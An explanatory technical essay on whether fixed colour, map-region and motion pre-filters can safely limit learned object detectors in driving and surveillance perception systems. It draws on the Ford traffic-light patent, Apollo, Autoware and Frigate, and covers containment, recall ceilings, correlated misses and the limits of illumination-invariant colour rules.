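# Can fixed, hand-designed input filters safely limit what a learned detector considers?

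## What a fixed pre-filter is and what it is meant to do

A perception system turns sensor data, such as camera images, radar returns or laser range measurements, into a list of things a machine should take account of, like a red light, a pedestrian or a car ahead. In most such systems today, the main component is a learned detector, a trained model (usually a neural network) that finds and labels objects in the data. Many designs pair it with a fixed pre-filter, a much simpler, hand-written rule that determines which pixels, points or regions may become detections. For example, a rule might admit only strongly coloured pixels, or only the part of the image where a map places a traffic light.

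An engineer can read such a rule in a minute but can't read a neural network that way. The rule also works the same way every day. It is therefore reasonable, up to a point, to treat the filter as a safety limit on the network, because it prevents some errors, though it also causes others.

### A traffic light, step by step

A clear example is a Ford patent, *Traffic-Light Detection and Classification Using Computer Vision and Deep Learning* (Moosaei, Goh and colleagues, 2020), from a family first filed in November 2016. It describes a car with a forward-facing camera and software that averages the brightness of the upper part of each image to tell day from night. During the day, the software converts the image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, and drops every pixel whose saturation falls below a threshold. At night it does the same with a different colour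 format and channel. Moosaei and colleagues suggest running several thresholds in parallel, such as 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250, to allow for different strengths of sunlight.

The filtering leaves scattered blobs. The software traces a closed outline around each one and discards those with the wrong size or shape. A traffic light is about as wide as it is tall, so in the patent's worked example the software discards a street lamp and a road sign, both more than twice as wide as tall, and keeps a red light. It then cuts the matching rectangle out of the original image and passes it to a neural network, which scores the crop against several classes: red, yellow, green, perhaps several arrows, and "not a traffic light". Depending on the result, the car can warn the driver or brake.

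Each crop that reaches the network is a candidate, meaning an image region, group of points or tracked object that the system could report as an object. The network has a "not a traffic light" class, so it can reject a shop sign that the colour rule let through, but it cannot recover a light that the rule missed. If low sun washes out a red light so that its pixels fall below every threshold, the rule produces no crop and the network never runs on that light. Moosaei and colleagues call a failure to detect or classify a traffic light a serious safety violation that may end in death. The benefit they claim for the filter is speed.

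### Kinds of rule

The Ford design relies on a colour rule, and medical imaging uses the same arrangement. In one method from *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (2014), the software divided each pixel's blue value by the sum of its red and green values, thresholded the result to find possible dividing cells, and ran a small neural network on an 80-by-80-pixel patch around each. *Grey Level Texture Features for Segmentation of Chromogenic Dye RNAscope* (2024) uses a similar step, but reports that the colour rule cannot be very sensitive because the tissue stain is inconsistent. On the road, a similar problem comes from the illuminant, which is the light falling on a scene, described by its colour, strength and direction. When the illuminant changes, pixel values change even though the object has not.

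A fixed image region covers the same part of every frame, which suits a camera fixed to a wall. *Masks*, a page in the manual for the surveillance-camera software Frigate, explains how users draw polygons over rooftops, treetops or the sky, where no person should appear.

On a moving car, the region has to move too, and a map can supply it. In Apollo, an open-source driving system, the map stores each traffic light as four boundary points in three dimensions. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes how version 2.0 uses the car's estimated position to project those points into the camera image. The map, the camera calibration and the position estimate all contain errors, so the projection can land well away from the real light. The software therefore draws a larger rectangle around the projection, and a network searches only there. That rectangle is a region of interest, the part of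 the sensor data that a rule, often a map projection, selects for detection. Apollo also filters laser points by a map region. Autoware, another open-source driving system, widens its regions according to the calibration and vibration errors that the engineer enters. If the car has a planned route, Autoware considers only the lights on that route.

Rules of this kind depend on the map being correct, so an omission in the map file can make the car miss a real traffic light. According to Autoware's map instructions, the map-based detector skips any traffic light whose entry lacks a subtype or has the subtype "solid", so the camera does not detect that light.

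The remaining kind is a motion or speed rule. Frigate runs its object detector only after it has found movement in the picture. The default settings in Autoware's *Radar faraway dynamic objects detection with radar objects* cover distant objects that only the radar has picked up. They keep vehicles and pedestrians that are 80 to 1,000 metres away and moving at 5.5 metres per second or more, which is about 20 kilometres per hour, so almost no pedestrian qualifies. Ford's rule on stationary objects, which is relevant to the later discussion of crashes, is also of this kind.

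### Where the rule sits

The same rule has different effects at different points in the chain. In the Ford and Apollo designs, it removes data before the network runs. This saves the most computing, but nothing downstream can recover what the rule rejected.

A designer can instead let the network process the whole image, then discard detections outside chosen regions. Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, did this on a research car in Brazil. When a mapped light comes within 100 metres, their software projects into the image a sphere with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred on the light's stored position. The network proposes boxes anywhere in the frame, and the software discards every box whose centre lies outside all the projected spheres. The remaining box nearest to a mapped position sets the signal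 state. If no box remains, the state becomes "off", and the car slows and if necessary stops. Much of the design's safety comes from this cautious response to an empty result. Apollo similarly marks a light as "unknown" when its network finds nothing in the region.

A rule can also act even later, keeping the detection but suppressing the response to it. Frigate has tools at all three positions, and much of its manual deals with confusion between them. A motion mask stops movement in an area from starting the detector. An object filter mask discards a detection if the bottom centre of its box falls inside the masked area. A required zone leaves detection and tracking running everywhere but creates an alert only when an object enters the zone.

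Frigate's motion mask reduces the detector's work but does not limit its output. Users often mistake it for a filter in front of the network, but objects inside the mask can still be detected when movement nearby starts the detector. Too much masking also does harm. A person who walks into a masked area drops out of tracking and comes back as a new object, and because Frigate needs several high-confidence frames before it accepts a detection, the alert may come late or not at all.

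### Counting the errors

A miss, or false negative, is a relevant object that the system does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an object that is not there. Suppose a test drive passes 200 traffic lights, and the images also contain 4,800 other coloured patches. These numbers are invented, but the example follows the structure of the Ford pipeline.

| | Traffic lights | Other patches |
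|---|---|---|
| Filter rejects | 10 | 4,000 |
| Filter passes, network rejects | 10 | 755 |
| System reports a traffic light | 180 | 45 |
| Total | 200 | 4,800 |

There are 20 misses and 45 false alarms. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 180 of 225, or 80 per cent. Recall is the share of real objects found, and a system with a filter needs two recall figures. Filter recall is the share of objects that matter which the filter lets through, here 190 of 200, or 95 per cent. System recall is the share that the filter and detector together report, here 180 of 200, or 90 per cent. Testing the network only on crops would give a recall of 180 of 190 lights, nearly 95 per cent, because the test would leave out the ten lights that the filter removed.

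The words "that matter" make a difference in these definitions because a detection can be correct but irrelevant. Frigate's glossary notes that a correctly identified person in an area the user wants to ignore is not a false positive. Similarly, in driving, a detector may report a traffic light that does not exist or a real one that governs another lane. A map filter helps with both, but only the first is a detector error.

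### Why designers use filters

The oldest reason for a pre-filter is to save computation. Before neural networks became dominant, a typical detector slid a window across the image and tested every position. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (Hosang, Benenson and colleagues, 2015) puts the number of windows at 10,000 to 100,000 per image for a single object size, and at one to ten million when size and proportions also vary. Running a computationally demanding network on every window was impractical, so a faster method had to reduce the number of candidates first. In the invented table, the filter cuts the network's work from 5,000 patches to 990. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats candidate selection as essential for a computationally demanding network, but warns that a selector that discards many true regions would severely damage accuracy.

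Filters also reduce false alarms. If Frigate keeps mistaking the base of a tree for a person, the user can mask that spot. Autoware's *detected_object_validation*, a set of rules that run after detection, is meant to eliminate obvious false positives. According to Autoware's radar documentation, stronger filtering makes real objects disappear, but with weaker filtering the car may never set off because noise keeps appearing as an obstacle in front of it.

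The third attraction is that people can read and test the rule. Autoware's few validation settings specify whether an object must overlap a mapped lane, how far its heading may differ from the lane's, how high above the road it may be, and which types of object the rule applies to. A reviewer can question each one. By default, the lane filter removes only objects of unknown type, so a recognised pedestrian is kept even when off the lane. That default reflects a judgement about which error is worse, and anyone can check it. A readable rule can still be wrong, as the skipped traffic lights show.

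### From hand-designed to learned proposals

Hand-designed filtering was briefly successful in general object detection and then largely disappeared. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, which ran a network on about 2,000 region proposals per image. The proposals came from Selective Search, which merges neighbouring patches of similar appearance and, as Hosang and colleagues note, has no learned parameters. Girshick and colleagues write that the proposals "define the set of candidate detections available to our detector". This makes Selective Search a pre-filter in the full sense, though its purpose was to let every plausible object through rather than to restrict the network.

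Two years later, in *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) trained a small network to make the proposals. On a standard test set, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent (mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall) with at most 300 proposals per image instead of 2,000. The time for proposals fell from 1,510 milliseconds to 10. Part of the speedup came from hardware, since Selective Search ran on an ordinary processor and the network on a graphics chip, but the gain in accuracy came from replacing the hand-written rule. Later designs dropped the separate proposal stage. *Multi-spectral Pedestrian Detection via Image Fusion and Deep Neural Networks* (French, Finlayson and Mackiewicz) traces the move to detectors that do everything in one pass. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) removed further hand-designed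 parts, including the preset boxes that earlier networks used as starting points.

Map and region rules survived in vehicles and robots, probably because they bring in information from outside the image. Selective Search worked from the same pixels as the network, so a network could learn to do its job better. A map, by contrast, records which light controls which lane. Google's engineers mapped more than four thousand traffic lights with the methods in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, partly for this purpose, and in 2019 Possatti and colleagues saw no method that could robustly pick out the relevant light from images alone. That advantage is narrowing. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) still counts maps among the aids for matching lights to lanes, but it also lists several learned systems that estimate relevance from road arrows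 and other cues in the camera image.

### Two meanings of a safe limit

The claim that a filter "safely bounds" a detector can mean that the system never reports anything the filter has rejected, and so never acts on it. This property, called containment, prevents false alarms outside the region the filter accepts, but not errors inside it. The claim can also mean that the filter never rejects anything dangerous. That requires filter recall at or very near 100 per cent for the objects that matter, across all the operating conditions (the places, speeds, weather and light for which the maker declares the system fit). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It needs different evidence for each claim. Reading the code may be enough to establish containment, but establishing filter recall requires real-world observations.

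Which claim matters more depends on which error is dangerous. A phantom obstacle can make a car brake hard for nothing, and a falsely detected green light can send it into a junction, but a missed pedestrian or red light can kill. A filter can only remove detections, whereas a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the detector during operation, raises an alarm or adds detections.

The two aims can conflict within a single component. An earlier version of Autoware had a filter that removed obstacles lying off the map, which required data relating the obstacles' coordinates to the map's. When that data was missing, the filter let every obstacle through, and the car went back to braking for things that might not be there. The designers gave up containment in this case because they judged a needless stop the smaller risk.

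## What a filter guarantees by construction and what it cannot

An engineer can prove containment without test data. The filter F and the learned detector D each give a candidate c a 1 for "accept" or a 0 for "reject". The system reports c only if F(c) = 1 and D(c) = 1.

The system reports a candidate c only if both F and D accept it, so when F(c) = 0 it does not report c, whatever the value of D(c). This guarantee holds for every possible set of network weights, unlike most useful statements about neural networks. Even if the developers trained the network on mislabelled images, or an attacker put up a poster that makes it output "green light" with full confidence, the system reports nothing that F has rejected. Because "F and D" means the same as "D and F", a rule that discards the network's boxes afterwards, like the one on Possatti and colleagues' research car, gives the same containment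 as one that crops the image first.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that F runs correctly. Short rules are easier to get right than networks, but programmers make mistakes in them too. In 2025 an Apollo user filed issue 15702 about the bitmap that stores Apollo's map region (Ecosyste.ms, *GitHub / ApolloAuto/apollo issues and pull requests*). According to the issue's title, the bitmap differs depending on which axis the software scans along, and one of the two results contains errors. This is a single user's claim, but it concerns the sort of code that a reviewer might approve after a quick look.

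F's inputs must also be correct. A map rule needs the sensor data, the map and the car's estimated position and heading. If the heading estimate is off by one degree, the region 70 metres ahead shifts sideways by 70 × tan 1°, or about 1.2 metres, which is roughly a third of a lane. Containment still holds for the region the software computed, but not for the piece of road the engineer intended. Apollo's traffic-light region also depends on the estimated position, so an attacker who can falsify the position can move the region off the light.

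Finally, every report has to pass through F. If a second sensor has its own route to the output, it can add objects that F rejected. This matters in current versions of Apollo.

### Measurements and objects

F works only on numbers from a sensor. Suppose a colour rule admits a patch only if at least 50 of its pixels exceed a certain redness. The proof then establishes that the system will never report a stop sign in a patch with fewer such pixels. It does not establish that there is no stop sign in that part of the street, because the sign may have faded or a branch may cover half of it.

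The second statement follows from the first only if every stop sign the car will encounter, in all its operating conditions, produces at least 50 sufficiently red pixels, which depends on paint, weather, cameras and trees.

Map rules have the same gap. "Outside the road" means that a measured position lies outside a polygon in a map file, and road works may have moved the lane since surveyors drew the polygon. Even with a perfect map, a child on the pavement is outside the road but may be about to run into it. Containment means that the system reports nothing on the pavement, whether the object there is a phantom or a child.

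### The recall ceiling

Let f be the filter recall, treated as a probability, and let d be the detector's recall on the objects that pass. An object reaches the output only if both steps accept it, so

system recall = P(F = 1) × P(D = 1, given F = 1) = f × d.

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two events both occur, and it doesn't require the filter and the detector to fail independently. Since d cannot exceed 1, system recall cannot exceed f.

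With a filter recall of 0.98 and a detector recall of 0.95, system recall is 0.931. Out of 1,000 objects that matter, the filter rejects 20, the detector misses 49 of the remaining 980, and the system reports 931. Even with a perfect detector, the system would still miss the 20 objects that the filter rejects. The filter's share of the misses also grows as the detector improves, from 20 of 69 at a detector recall of 0.95 to 20 of about 30 at 0.99. A filter that made sense with a weak detector can therefore become the main source of misses with a strong one, even if the filter hasn't changed.

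The calculation requires the detector's recall on the objects that pass the filter. Suppose instead that a team tests the network alone on all 1,000 objects and finds that it misses 50. Assume also that the network judges each object the same way with and without the filter. If none of those 50 are among the 20 that the filter removes, the combined system misses 70 and has a recall of 0.93. If the network would have missed all 20 anyway, the combined system misses only 50, and recall stays at 0.95. The true recall lies between these figures, and some overlap is likely because dim or washed-out objects are hard for both the filter and the network.

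A filter can raise system recall. By removing false alarms, it may allow the engineer to lower the score at which a network detection counts. If that raises the detector's recall on what passes from 0.95 to 0.98, and the filter's own recall is 0.98, system recall is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, compared with 0.95 for the network alone. This is a reasonable argument for filtering, but it depends on measured gains, because the construction guarantees only that system recall cannot exceed the filter's.

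### Misses that repeat

One reply to the ceiling is that a car approaching a sign collects many frames, and the filter needs to succeed in only a few of them. If the filter misses an object with probability 0.02 in each frame, and misses are independent across frames, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.02 to the tenth power, or about one in 100 million billion.

Now suppose the cause is low sun, which washes out 2 per cent of signs for the whole approach. A sign that fails the rule in the first frame also fails it in the other nine, so the chance that a sign is missed in all ten is still 0.02, or 20 signs in 1,000. The filter's recall per frame is 98 per cent in both cases, so a test on shuffled single images gives the two filters the same score. Only a test on whole approaches can show the difference.

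A mixture of persistent and random failures is closer to the bad case. If 1 per cent of signs fail persistently and the rest fail at random in about 1 per cent of frames, recall per frame is again 98 per cent. Over ten frames, random failures almost never cause a sign to be missed entirely, but the system still never reports the 10 signs in 1,000 that fail persistently. Networks also miss some signs persistently, but a fixed rule's consistency, which makes it easy to review, also makes it likely to repeat a mistake for as long as the light stays the same.

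Arguments from redundancy often omit the possibility that redundant measurements fail together. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, which describes the project's radar and lidar software, explains that the tracker estimates an obstacle's velocity from several measurements because all of them failing is much less likely than one failing. But these measurements, the shifts of an anchor point, of the centre of the obstacle's box and of the box's corners, all come from the same laser points, so a filter that removes those points removes every measurement. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, are more careful. They state that their formula for the chance of seeing no crash during testing assumes that testing is representative and that faults are random and independent. If a filter fails whenever the sun is low, its faults are not random and independent,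 and testing only at midday would be unrepresentative because it would miss them.

Short gaps can also cause harm, so ten frames is not a safe allowance. In a simulated run from *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for them. It then failed to detect the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if the road were clear. Detection resumed too late to avoid a collision. The study found that such outcomes often came from a chain of failures, and here the second failure was that the planner acted immediately on an empty result. The number of consecutive misses a system can tolerate therefore depends as much on the planner as on the filter.

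### Combining filters

Engineers often use more than one filter, and can require a candidate to pass all of them (AND) or any of them (OR). Suppose the invented traffic-light drive from the previous section has a second filter that performs as well as the first and fails independently of it. The table gives the average numbers of candidates that pass.

| | Traffic lights (of 200) | Other patches (of 4,800) |
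|---|---|---|
| One filter | 190 | 800 |
| Two filters, AND | 180.5 | 133 |
| Two filters, OR | 199.5 | 1,467 |

Combining the two filters with AND cuts the clutter to a sixth but roughly doubles the number of lost lights. OR recovers almost every light but nearly doubles the clutter that the network has to reject, which creates more opportunities for false alarms. Recall falls further as more filters are joined with AND, and five independent filters with a recall of 0.98 each have a joint recall of only 0.90. AND also gives a stronger containment guarantee, because every report satisfies both rules, whereas with OR a report is only guaranteed to satisfy at least one.

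Again, the rules may not fail independently. If both depend on colour and both fail in low sun, combining them with OR recovers very little. OR helps most when the rules fail for different reasons, as a colour rule and a map rule probably would. Whether or not the rules are independent, the recall of AND is at most that of its weaker filter, and the recall of OR is at least that of its better one.

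Both forms occur in practice. The Ford patent's parallel thresholds amount to OR if the software keeps the candidates from every threshold. *感知模块详述*, a Chinese-language guide to Apollo's newer perception software, describes an example of AND. An optional step that separates out background processes only points that are inside the map region, have not been labelled as ground by an earlier step, and do not belong to objects already detected. If the ground step wrongly labels a tyre on the road as ground, the background step never receives the tyre's points, even though the map rule passed them.

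According to Autoware, its point-cloud tools include one filter that removes points outside mapped lanes and another that removes points inside mapped areas of a chosen type. Running them in series acts as an AND, since only points that pass both filters remain. Later in the pipeline, Autoware's reference implementation is closer to an OR. In one configuration, it merges objects from several detectors before tracking and adds radar tracks afterwards. One detector can then supply an object that another misses, but false detections from any of them can also get through.

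### Fewer candidates and fewer false alarms

The share of irrelevant patches that a filter removes does not determine how much it reduces false alarms. In the invented drive, the single filter removed 4,000 of the 4,800 irrelevant patches, or 83 per cent. The network wrongly reported 45 of the 800 that passed. If it would also have wrongly reported 5 of the 4,000 removed patches without the filter, then the filter reduced false alarms from 50 to 45, or 10 per cent.

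A colour rule could plausibly save a great deal of computing but prevent few errors. It rejects dull-coloured patches that the network would nearly always have rejected too, and the patches it passes include brake lights and neon signs, which are the most likely to fool the network.

Rejecting a small part of the input can also remove many false alarms. Frigate's mask over the base of a tree, for example, covers a tiny part of the picture but perhaps removes most of them. In general, the reduction equals the share of the detector's own false alarms that fall where the filter rejects. An engineer can find this share only by running the detector without the filter on the same data and seeing where its errors lie, not by counting candidates.

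### Apollo's lidar filter

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of three-dimensional points, much of it from buildings and trees. Apollo describes a map-region filter that removes those points, followed by a network that detects cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians.

The map supplies polygons that outline road surfaces and junctions. The software converts the polygons and the laser points to a common coordinate system centred on the lidar. It then lays a flat grid of cells 0.25 metres wide over the area and marks each cell 1 if it belongs to the region and 0 if it does not. The grid has a default range of 70 metres. If that means 70 metres in each direction, there are 560 cells along a side and 313,600 in all, which take up about 39 kilobytes at one bit per cell. For each laser point that falls on the grid, the software looks up the point's cell and, if the cell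 contains a 1, adds the point to the list that the filter outputs.

A reviewer can follow every step of the rule and see from its settings what it excludes. It rejects everything beyond 70 metres, a distance that a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers in two and a half seconds. The network's own grid reaches only 60 metres by default, so at long range the grid is the tighter limit. Because the software treats each cell as entirely inside or outside the region, the region's edge is accurate only to about a quarter of a metre.

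For pedestrians, the important setting is the margin, the distance by which the region extends beyond the polygons. Its default is 0 metres, so if the polygon stops at the kerb, a person standing one step back is outside the region. With a margin of 2 metres, the filter would begin to pass that person's points about 1.4 seconds before they reached the road at a normal walking pace. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 20 metres in that time. A margin would also absorb position errors like the 1.2-metre shift above, but it would leave more walls and hedges for the network to deal with.

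By default, Apollo's filter limits what the software reports more than it limits what the network receives. The table of settings in Apollo's document lists an option named "use_full_cloud", which is on by default and makes the software compute the network's input from the whole original cloud, although the document's prose describes the network as receiving only the listed points. The input is a grid of 512 by 512 cells with eight numbers for each cell, such as the greatest height and the number of points. The list of in-region points enters the same step separately, and the step outputs obstacles inside the region.

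Containment still holds, because the proof allowed D to be anything, including a function of the entire scene. But containment does not prevent data outside the region from affecting results inside it. The network shrinks its grid layer by layer and then enlarges it again, which mixes information from neighbouring cells, so points on the pavement can change the score of a car on the road. This should sometimes help, since a car parked half over the kerb keeps its full outline, but it can also turn a detection into a miss. In the terms used earlier, the surroundings can change d even though f stays the same. Switching the option off would prevent outside data from affecting results inside the region, though the developers would probably have to retrain the network on clouds that end abruptly at the edge of the road.

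Apollo applies the same map rule to radar objects before combining them with the lidar results. Combining the sensors is a form of OR, so one sensor can recover objects that the other misses, but only if the map rule accepts them. If L, R and M stand for acceptance by the lidar detector, the radar detector and the map rule, then "(L and M) or (R and M)" is the same as "(L or R) and M". The second sensor therefore cannot recover an object that the rule rejects because of an error in the map, and the recall of the combined system cannot exceed that of the map rule.

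### Whether current versions keep the design

Apollo's document is undated, but Apollo's index for the same set of documents lists perception guides for versions 2.5 and 3.0, which puts it at around 2018. *Lidar 数据处理*, a repost of what looks like a later edition, gives a different default range, 120 metres, with the same 0.25-metre cells. According to the release notes for version 9.0, Apollo has also replaced CNNSeg, the network described above, with CenterPoint as the default for lidar. The full-cloud setting in the old document therefore belongs to a network that is no longer the default.

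The map-region filter has remained in Apollo. *Perception 感知模块*, an undated third-party guide to the newer code, lists it as the second of seven lidar steps, ahead of the detector. The guide also lists a filter after the detector that can apply the region's boundary again. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解*, from the same site, puts ground detection before the map-region filter instead of after it, but also places both before the detector. The notes in Apollo's *Release 11.0*, a later version than the 10.0 release that Gopal (2024) reported in December 2024, mention no removal of the filter.

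Neither guide specifies whether CenterPoint receives the full cloud. Apollo's data format allows either option. *感知模块详述* and the how-to *如何添加新的lidar检测算法* both show that each lidar frame keeps the complete cloud and stores the in-region points as a separate list. Which of these a detector uses depends on its code, so anyone making a safety argument for a particular car would have to check that code and the settings in use.

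A larger change is that the newer software adds obstacle detection by camera and by a type of radar that also measures height. In the old document, Apollo combined only lidar and radar, and the map rule applied to both. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解* describes no map-region step for either addition, so by that account an object outside the mapped road can reach the output without passing the lidar filter. Containment is then guaranteed only for the lidar path, not for the whole car. The car could report false detections beyond the kerb, but it may also notice a real hazard that the map rule would have removed.

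## How changing light defeats fixed colour rules

Pixel values change with the light, so the same stop sign can pass a colour rule at noon and fail it at sunset even if the code is correct. A colour rule's filter recall is therefore meaningful only for a stated range of lighting.

### What a pixel value records

A colour camera stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. On a scale from 0 to 1, each number is roughly

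illuminant × surface reflectance × sensor response + stray light,

cut off at 1. Reflectance is the share of the light of that colour that the surface sends back. A fuller model adds up the product over all visible wavelengths. Van de Sande, Gevers and Snoek (2009), in *Evaluating Color Descriptors for Object and Scene Recognition*, use the simpler version, which holds when each sensor responds only to a narrow band of wavelengths. A change of light then turns a pixel (R, G, B) into

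(aR + o₁, bG + o₂, cB + o₃).

If a, b and c are equal, the light has become brighter or dimmer, as when a cloud passes. If they differ, the light has changed colour. The offsets o₁, o₂ and o₃ stand for light that never picked up the surface's colour, most of which drivers would call glare, such as sunlight scattered by haze or inside the lens, or reflected off a glossy coating.

The cut-off at 1 is called clipping. When the formula gives 1.1, the camera stores 1.0 and loses the difference. Traffic lights are especially prone to clipping because they emit their own light, which is often bright enough to exceed the limit. The lamp's colour doesn't depend on the sun, but sunlight reflected from its lens adds an offset.

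### Hue, saturation and normalised colour

Most colour rules try to separate colour from brightness. Hue is a position on a colour circle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. When red is the largest channel, hue is 60 × (G − B) / (max − min), where max and min are the largest and smallest channel values. Saturation is (max − min) / max, which is 0 for grey and 1 for a pure colour. Normalised colour divides each channel by the sum of all three.

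Suppose a rule for finding red signs accepts any pixel whose hue is within 25 degrees of red and whose saturation is at least 0.5. The table applies this rule to invented values.

| Surface and conditions | Pixel | Hue | Saturation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red sign, white light | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | 0° | 0.83 | passes |
| Red sign, half as much light | (0.3, 0.05, 0.05) | 0° | 0.83 | passes |
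| Red sign, glare of 0.5 in each channel | (1.0, 0.6, 0.6) | 0° | 0.40 | rejected |
| Red sign, six times overexposed | (1.0, 0.6, 0.6) | 0° | 0.40 | rejected |
| Red sign, light weak in red (0.3, 1.0, 1.0) | (0.18, 0.1, 0.1) | 0° | 0.44 | rejected |
| White board, white light | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | none | 0 | rejected |
| White board, orange light (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4, 0.16) | 22.5° | 0.80 | passes |

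Halving the light changes nothing, because a common factor cancels in all three measures. Zickler, Mallick and colleagues, in *Color Subspaces as Photometric Invariants*, make the same point about shading on matte surfaces. (Van de Sande and colleagues list saturation as cancelling nothing, but the ratio used here does cancel a common factor.)

Glare instead adds an equal offset to every channel. The offset cancels in the differences G − B and max − min, so hue stays the same, but it doesn't cancel in the denominator of saturation or of normalised colour. In the third row, red reaches 1.1 and clips to 1.0 while the other channels rise to 0.6, so saturation is 0.40. Even without clipping, it would be only 0.45. The rule accepts the sign with glare of up to 0.4.

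Clipping undermines even the protection against changes in brightness, as the overexposed sign shows. It can also shift hue. A red lamp with true values of (4.0, 0.8, 0.4) has a hue of about 7 degrees, but the camera stores (1.0, 0.8, 0.4), which has a hue of 40 degrees, so the rule rejects the lamp as orange.

None of the three measures cancels a change in the colour of the light.

Hue survives both dimming and glare, but it is unstable near grey, as van de Sande and colleagues note. A grey pixel of (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) has no hue, and sensor noise of 0.01 in one channel can give it the hue of pure red or pure green. Without the saturation test, the filter could accept such pixels. An engineer could replace that test with a requirement that red exceed green by 0.25. The sign with glare would pass, with a difference of 0.40, but the same sign without glare would fail in light 40 per cent as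 strong, where the difference is 0.20.

The parallel thresholds in Ford's patent soften this trade-off. If they are on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the sign with glare has a saturation of 102 and passes the thresholds of 50 and 100 but not 150. But the threshold of 50 also lets through more clutter, including much brick and wood, because it admits anything with a saturation above about 0.2.

The washed-out sign matters more than the white board because the network never receives the sign. How often this happens on real roads needs to be measured.

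### What a single pixel cannot settle

*SAFE* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that white light on a red surface and red light on a white surface give the same observation. The white board under orange light has the same pixel value as an orange-brown board under white light, so no rule that uses only that pixel can distinguish them.

A grey card that reflects half the light in every channel produces pixel colour p under a light of colour 2p, where p can be any colour with no channel at zero. A pixel rule whose answer for the card never changed with the light would therefore have to accept all of these colours or none.

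A rule that considers the whole image can use more information, such as shading and outlines, but Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs (*In Search of Illumination Invariants*) proved that this isn't enough either for single-channel (grey) images. For any two smooth images with no completely black pixels, say one of a stop sign and one of a hedge, there is a matte object that looks like the first image under one distant light and like the second under another.

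Suppose a function of an image never changes when only the light changes. The sign and the hedge could be images of one object in different light, so the function must give both the same value. This applies to every pair of images, so the function is constant and can't tell any images apart. Jacobs, Belhumeur and Basri (1998) had reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing images under variable illumination*. An earlier proof by Moses and Ullman allowed objects made of disconnected flat patches, whereas Chen and colleagues' object is a single smooth surface.

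### How the proof works

Call the two images I and J. At each point of the surface, let α be the albedo (the share of light that the paint reflects) and let n be an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out of the surface. Let s and l be arrows pointing towards the two lights, with lengths equal to their strengths. For a matte surface without shadows,

I = α (s · n) and J = α (l · n).

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates the albedo and leaves

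(I l − J s) · n = 0.

This condition constrains only the slope of the surface. In *On the Effect of Illumination and Face Recognition*, Ho and Kriegman work through a case in which the first image is lit from 45 degrees to the left and the second from 45 degrees to the right. If a pixel's brightness is I in the first image and J in the second, the slope along its row must be (I − J) / (I + J). Where I is 0.6 and J is 0.2, the slope is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The surface rises to the right at that pixel, so it faces the left-hand light and is brighter in the first image.

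Adding up these slopes from the left edge gives the height of every pixel, which defines a shape. The heights along the left edge can follow any smooth curve, so many shapes are solutions. Either of the original equations then gives the albedo. If the albedo is above 1, making the lights stronger lowers it. The slope along a row is never steeper than 45 degrees, so lights at 45 degrees reach every point and no shadows invalidate the equations.

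The equations leave out interreflection, light that bounces from one part of the object to another. When Chen and colleagues include it, they prove the result only for continuous functions, whose values change little when the image changes little. They make the paint darker and the lights stronger by the same factor. If the paint reflects a hundredth as much light and the lights are a hundred times stronger, the image from direct light is unchanged, but each further bounce weakens the light by an additional factor of a hundred. A large enough factor therefore brings the object's images as close as desired to I and J, though they may never match exactly. Because the function is continuous, its values on those images also come as close as desired to its values on I and J.

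A pass-or-fail rule is not continuous, so it could in principle avoid the conclusion of this version of the theorem, but only if every image it accepts, or every image it rejects, lay exactly on the boundary between the two. The smallest change to an image there can flip the result, so sensor noise would make the rule useless.

### Why road signs are a special case

The theorem allows the imaginary object to have any shape and paint. Ho and Kriegman illustrate this with photographs of Marilyn Monroe and Cary Grant. A single matte surface could produce both, but it is unlikely to look like a face. A system that handles only faces, or only road signs, can rule out such surfaces.

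The theorem does not apply to flat objects. A flat matte surface faces the same way everywhere, so a distant light multiplies its whole image by a single number. This preserves the pattern of paint and the direction in which brightness changes at each point. Ho and Kriegman point out that this direction is an invariant for flat objects and can tell them apart. Road signs are flat and standardised, so the theorem does not by itself rule out using colour rules for them.

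Colour images also contain information that the theorem leaves out. *Invariant Descriptors for Intrinsic Reflectance Optimization* (2022) uses the fact that neighbouring pixels usually share the same light, which cancels when one pixel's value is divided by the other's. On a stop sign, the white letters can serve as the reference. Suppose they reflect (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The red-to-green ratio is then 6 for the red paint and 1 for the letters. Orange light doubles these to 12 and 2, but the paint's ratio is still six times the letters'. For a white board with grey lettering, dividing one ratio by the other would give 1 under any single light.

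Glare defeats this test too, because the offset of 0.5 and clipping reduce the sixfold contrast to about 1.7. Comparing the sign with the background instead of the letters has another weakness, since a red sign shows little contrast against a red-brick wall.

Fully cancelling the effects of changing light can also remove the colour that the rule was meant to test. Van de Sande and colleagues describe a normalisation that subtracts each channel's average and divides the result by the channel's spread. This cancels changes in the light's brightness and colour, as well as offsets, provided that no pixel values clip. It also makes a red sign with white letters identical to a blue sign with the same white letters, because the letters are the brighter part in every channel.

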